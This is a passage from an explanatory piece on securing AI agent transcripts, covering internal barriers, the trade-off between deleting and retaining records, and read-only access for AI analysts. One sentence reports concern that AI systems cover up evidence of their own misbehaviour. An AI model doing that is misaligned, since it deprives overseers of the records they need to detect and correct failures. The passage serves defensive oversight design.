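- highly sensitive information, such as training methods and internal incidents at AI companies

METR keeps the last two behind internal barriers. In May, this system failed because someone had put data where a tool for publishing transcripts could reach it. METR now runs its public applications separately from its internal systems. A company that wants to publish parts of its email assistant's transcripts should likewise copy the redacted versions to a separate system rather than let a public website filter the full database.

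An organisation can also avoid holding the data. Longpre and colleagues recognised that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally.

Deleting transcripts reduces the damage a thief can do, but it destroys evidence. Anthropic could not have found its January incident in August if it had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, as it did with customers' data by default in 2025. But test transcripts contain little personal data, so the same argument wouldn't justify keeping every employee's mail for seven months.

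The company behind the email assistant could delete ordinary transcripts after a few weeks and keep those that triggered an alert or a report until engineers had found the cause and tested the repair. It could then remove the employee's mail and keep only what the regression test needs. But the company would also delete the transcript of any attack that triggered no alert and that nobody reported, which is a serious weakness. Keeping a small random sample of ordinary transcripts for longer would help the company notice common failures it had missed, but probably not rare ones.

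Access limits should apply to AI agents as well as people. METR argued in October 2026 that, as AI systems start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, developers should treat the tools that record and display the systems' behaviour as critical to security. An AI analyst that searches transcripts needs permission to read them, but not to edit or delete them. The company should also record who opens each transcript, so that after a break-in it can find out whose mail the intruder read.
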